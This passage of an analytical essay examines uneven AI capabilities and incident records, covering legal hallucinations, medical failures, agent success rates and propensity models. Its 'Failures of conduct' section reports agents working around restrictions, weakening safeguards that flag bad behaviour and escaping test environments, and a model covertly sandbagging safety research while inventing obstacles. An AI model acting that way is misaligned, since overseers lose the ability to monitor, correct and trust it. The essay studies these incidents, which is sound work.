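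In the consultants experiment, training in how to prompt slightly improved the quality of the shoe work. On the brand case, the trained group did worst, with 60 percent right compared with 71 percent for the group given GPT-4 without training. That difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about 22 points, but there is no sign that the training protected anyone. It covered how to use the tool but not where the tool fails, and it may have made people more willing to depend on it. General knowledge of AI may not help either. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that about 500 people in two experiments did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, and concludes that AI literacy did not fix this.

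**Showing users the profile.** None of these experiments gave people a system's scores on different abilities before asking them to rely on it. Providing the scores is a promising idea, because the participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* did not work out the agents' strengths and weaknesses from experience. A hospital could at least learn from a profile that a system is weak at reading images. A profile would have helped the consultants less. The brand case and some of the shoe tasks both involve analysing a business, so a high score for analysis could have made them trust the wrong answer even more. They needed a warning about the specific case, which a predictor based on rated task demands, such as ADeLe, could in principle provide. A fair test would be to show its predictions to half the participants and measure whether they catch more errors than the other half without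 rejecting more right answers.

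## Failures and uneven performance in real use

Nobody seems to have run that trial, but AI companies have started to publish how often their systems succeed at the work their own staff give them.

### Success rates at work

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, agents needed no human help to complete an estimated 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and an estimated 25 percent of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

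AI agents passed 79 percent of training-run checks but completed 25 percent of coding jobs, even though programming has a reputation as AI's strongest skill. This gap is hard to interpret. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the other 75 percent of coding jobs as failures, although some may have needed only one answer from a colleague. The coding jobs may also be longer or harder than the checks. Without figures for people on the same tasks, nobody can convert these percentages into the human standard deviations that the jaggedness index (J) requires.

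OpenAI also found that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70 percent of one kind of task and 10 percent of another. If researchers raise the first kind's share of the work from 20 to 60 percent, overall success rises from 22 to 46 percent, although the agents are no better than before. Other measures show that agents did improve, so a change in delegation can't be the whole explanation. Still, users who learn where a system is weak can make it much more useful, even if its abilities stay the same.

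The researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The study sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. They said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between people and agents in producing ideas may already be narrowing.

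METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, found a similar contrast between checkable work and work that takes judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline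 above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR's results are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size, because the update includes few tasks that depend on judgement and most of its human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizon data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

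The investor Ramez Naam thinks such measures greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal figures are only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

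Part of this gap may come from requiring an 80 percent success rate. Suppose nobody could finish 15 percent of real tasks without asking a question, perhaps because the instructions leave out a file name. An agent would then have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon on real tasks would be about a quarter of its horizon on well-specified ones. That factor of four would still leave most of Naam's gap unexplained. The extrapolated estimates could also be too high.

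The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Overall performance has clearly risen very fast, but a single percentage doesn't show whether Fable has a moderate chance of success on every kind of project, or succeeds reliably on some kinds and almost never on others. In the second case, clients could use it much more safely, provided the developer published results by kind of project.

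### Gaps that are harder to see

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take only 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of business students had submitted it. But he stopped before launch because the model had assumed it could easily build systems that did not yet exist, and he feared it would take customers' money without providing good service.

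Such a weakness is harder to spot than a miscount because the plan looks like expert work to the user, and the problem appears only when customers pay. Mollick also admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a fault lies in the model, in his instructions or in a difference of taste. Anyone who records failures will face the same difficulty.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, proposes a way to predict where the gaps in AI abilities will be. Robots learn to walk in simulation because a floor doesn't react to them, but they learn to hammer much less well because a small error in simulating the forces between hand and hammer can lead them to learn a technique that fails in reality. Programs and mathematical proofs are like the floor, since a computer can check them exactly, and AI has improved fastest there. Most office work depends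 on other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

Lee's explanation fits METR's results, and it could be tested by rating how easy various jobs are to simulate before measuring AI's success at them. It fits OpenAI's figures less well, because inference and serving code is still code. Such code may depend on particular hardware and private systems that training does not reproduce, but this would need separate evidence, because otherwise the theory could be made to explain any result.

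### Weak subgroups in medical imaging

Medical researchers found a similar problem before chatbots existed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

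Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the network did better on patients whose doctors had already found the problem than on those who still needed a diagnosis. The researchers call this hidden stratification, because the data contain groups that nobody has labelled. A profile with one score for reading X-rays would not have revealed the weakness, and neither would J. Someone first had to suspect that drains mattered and mark which images contained them.

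### Other cases in medicine

Average accuracy can also fail to carry over to a new hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examines software from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The software missed 67 percent of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. These figures are unusually informative because the researchers counted all 38,455 stays, including those where nothing went wrong.

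Some errors leave little evidence. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper on research interviews and found that about 1 percent of the transcripts contained phrases nobody had spoken. The Associated Press reported that year that the company Nabla had used Whisper to build a tool that transcribed medical appointments and deleted the recordings to protect patients' data. A doctor who doubted a transcript therefore could not check it against the recording. The study's interviews were not medical appointments, so the error rate in clinics could be higher or lower.

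*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a third case, involving a member of the public, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in such amounts. Three months later he went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning or a question about the purpose.

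Bromide can be a sensible substitute in cleaning products, so the model may have got the chemistry right but failed to find out what the man wanted. Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots found a similar weakness. But without a record of the conversation, nobody can tell how much the model contributed to the man's decision.

### Invented citations in court

The best-documented series of AI errors comes from lawyers' use of AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

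Two years later the problem was well known but persisted. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court in London found that 18 of the 45 cases cited for the claimant did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer used AI tools, including products made for legal research, to prepare an outline. Colleagues at another firm turned it into a brief without knowing that it came from AI tools. About 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge who reviewed the brief wrote that the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

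These cases fit the idea that a strength can hide a weakness. The models wrote convincing legal prose, which led readers to assume that the citations were equally good. An ability profile could have shown the gap. The one by Hendrycks and colleagues gave neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 any points for avoiding invented facts, but it was published after all three cases. That one low score identifies the problem, and the scatter of the other scores would not have helped a lawyer.

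By 2025, invented citations no longer surprised anyone who followed the news, and a lawyer could have caught one in minutes by searching a legal database. The harm continued because people did not check, sometimes because they did not know that a colleague or client had used AI.

### Failures of conduct

In several incidents in 2026, agents were able to do their tasks but did something they should not have. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported the same month that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant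 to flag problematic AI behaviour.

A low ability score would not have predicted these incidents, in which agents got around restrictions. Getting around a restriction takes some skill, so a more capable system could cause more of them. They also have a different cause from errors of ability such as invented citations, so counting the two together could hide a link between unevenness and errors of ability.

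Failures of ability and failures of conduct can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, but they may have misunderstood the instructions. Researchers could test this by showing an agent the same instructions in a separate session and asking whether they permit the action. If the agent correctly answers no but still takes the action when working on a task, poor understanding is an unlikely explanation.

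A model's conduct can also distort its ability scores. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work looked like AI capabilities research, but about 10 percent when it looked like safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

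A tester who used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's coding performance by more than a third. A tester who listed the two versions as separate skills would have found an uneven profile, even though both require the same abilities. Giving a model the same task in several settings helps to separate inability from unwillingness. The model's best result is better evidence of its ability than its lower results are. A large drop in one setting suggests that the model is unwilling to do the work there, although an unfamiliar setting can also confuse a model.

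### Measuring propensities

Psychologists distinguish what people can do from what they tend to do, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply the distinction to AI. They call a systematic tendency, such as avoiding risk or flattering the user, a propensity. More ability is never a disadvantage in the usual statistical models, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Each task therefore has an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The chance that a system with propensity θ succeeds is

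P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is the standard logistic curve. The number a sets how steeply the chance falls at the edges of the band, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. If u is infinite, too much of the trait does no harm, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for an ability.

In one of the researchers' examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system would take the first option, and a reckless one would take the third. On a scale where higher values mean more caution, the ideal band runs from −3 to 1. With the researchers' rule for steepness and a starting value of 1, a system at −1 is certain to succeed. A system at either end of the band has about a 54 percent chance of success, and one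 at 3 has about a 4 percent chance.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models for four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and a tendency to give answers about things they don't know. Before testing, they pushed the models in one direction or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and abilities together predicted better than either alone.

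This is good evidence that a profile of abilities leaves out something useful. It is less clear how far the method would help with agents that break rules, because the researchers induced the tendencies instead of finding them in ordinary use, and used easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would not affect the answers. Persistence would be an interesting trait to add, since an agent with too little of it gives up on hard tasks and one with too much may look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI suggested that its agents' behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

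An invented legal citation probably involves both ability and propensity, because the model lacks knowledge of a suitable case and answers anyway. A developer could reduce such errors by improving the model's legal knowledge or by making it more likely to acknowledge gaps in that knowledge, but only the first change would raise its score on a test of legal knowledge.

Propensities also don't belong in an index of scatter, because a high score for caution is good for one task and bad for another. It would be more useful to list propensities separately, with the tasks for which each is too high or too low.

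### What incident records leave out

Records of AI failures rarely show how often a system was used without failing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers wrote with AI in the same period, so the database can't show whether the error rate rose or fell.

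Growth in use alone can make a system look more dangerous. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At a constant rate of incidents per user, incidents would have grown by the same factor. Use also became more ambitious, as the share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. Incident records lack counts of uses by length of task, but the study shows that a developer can produce them without reading users' conversations.

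Reporting is also selective, and the total can depend heavily on who is counting. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A month later, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The two counts may use different definitions.

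People are more likely to discover errors that are easy to check. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation and can easily tell whether the case exists. But a subtly wrong reading of a real case may never be noticed, and a patient who recovers despite bad advice may not know that it was bad.

Selective reporting could create a false link between unevenness and incidents. Suppose an uneven system and an even one each make 100 errors in 10,000 uses. Half of the uneven system's errors surprise people, compared with a tenth of the even system's. If people report 10 percent of surprising errors and 1 percent of ordinary ones, the records will contain on average 5.5 errors by the uneven system and 1.9 by the even one. The uneven system would appear almost three times as dangerous.

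Finally, incident records seldom give the exact version of the model, and almost never include a profile of its abilities measured beforehand. A researcher who measures the profile after an accident already knows which weakness to look for, and most systems have enough weak scores that one of them could seem to explain nearly any failure. School psychologists had the same problem when they searched 66 abilities for a child's weaknesses.

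### Data that could link unevenness to incidents

In a proper study, researchers would measure each system's ability profile twice before anyone used it, with the tools its users would have, and record the results. Developers or hospitals would then count all uses by kind of task. Since people miss many errors, experts would also examine a random sample of outputs, including those nobody complained about. For each error, they would note whether it came from a lack of ability, the system's conduct or the user's instructions.

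With such data, researchers could fit a model of this form:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(uses) + b₀ + b₁ × average + b₂ × J + b₃ × (average × J) + b₄ × lowest relevant score

Including the number of uses turns the count into a rate. The coefficients b₂ and b₃ would show whether scatter improves the prediction once the average and the weakest relevant ability are known. Researchers should compare systems on the same mix of tasks, or include the task mix as a variable in the model, because a system in an emergency department will cause more serious incidents than one that drafts newsletters.

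Suppose an even system makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses, and an uneven one makes 50 percent more such errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 800,000 uses of each system, with about 200 errors in total. Large developers have far more uses than that. The main obstacle is that the study would compare only two systems, which probably differ in much besides scatter, such as their propensities and safeguards. A firm answer requires many systems, and therefore data from several competing companies.

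Updates offer a partial solution, because a hospital's staff and cases stay much the same when a new version of a model changes its profile of abilities. If hospitals switched versions on different, randomly chosen dates, researchers could separate the effect of the new version from other changes over time. They would still need many updates to separate the effect of unevenness from that of a higher average, because a new version usually changes both.

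To study misplaced trust, researchers would also have to know what users expected. For a random sample of cases, staff could estimate how likely the system is to be right, both before and after seeing its answer. Experts who have not seen those estimates would then judge whether the answer was correct.
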